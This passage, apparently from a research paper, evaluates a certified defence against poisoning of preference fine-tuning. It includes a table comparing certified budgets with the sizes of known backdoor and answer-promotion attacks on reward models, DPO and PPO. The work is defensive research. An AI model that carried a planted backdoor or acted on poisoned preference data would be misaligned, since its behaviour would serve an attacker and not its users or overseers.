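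A developer could remove the difference in speed by using only the sign as the reward. Certified signs would then be unchanged scores, so the step-by-step argument for unchanged scores would apply if every sign in the run were certified. SignCert-PO can't meet that condition because it sets $\epsilon$ so that some answers in each batch fail certification.

A stable sign can also be wrong. During training with SignCert-PO, the Pythia 1B reward model agreed with the gold model on only about 60% of comparisons. That was better than with the ordinary method, where agreement fell towards 50%, but many answers still moved in the wrong direction.

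### Certified budgets and real attacks

The poisoning experiments show how large a certificate would need to be to cover known attacks.

| Result | Corrupted examples | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| **Certified** | | |
| First token after DPO, 20 votes (45.5% of OLMo-1B prompts) | 9 | – |
| Choice of tool after fine-tuning, 500 votes (median case) | 249 | 0.5% |
| **Attacks that worked** | | |
| Promoting one answer, reward model | 90 | 0.3% |
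| Backdoor, reward model | 212 | 0.5% |
| Promoting one answer, policy | 300 | 1% |
| Backdoor through DPO | about 640 | 1.5% |
| Backdoor through PPO | about 2,130 | 5% |
| Longer answers, policy | 16,500 | 5% |

The DPO certificate covers attacks up to a tenth the size of the smallest one in the table. It assumes that one false label gives the attacker complete control of a copy, but real attacks need many more, so ten false labels would not necessarily be enough to change a voting model's behaviour.

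Adding copies would give each one less data and make answers slower. Certifying a vote against 640 changes takes at least 1,281 copies. At 0.3 seconds per copy, as in the tool-calling test, one short answer would take more than six minutes on a single processor.

Assigning the data by annotator would help more, because a budget of nine would then cover nine malicious annotators. The certificate would cover the 640 false labels in the DPO attack if nine people had supplied about 71 each.
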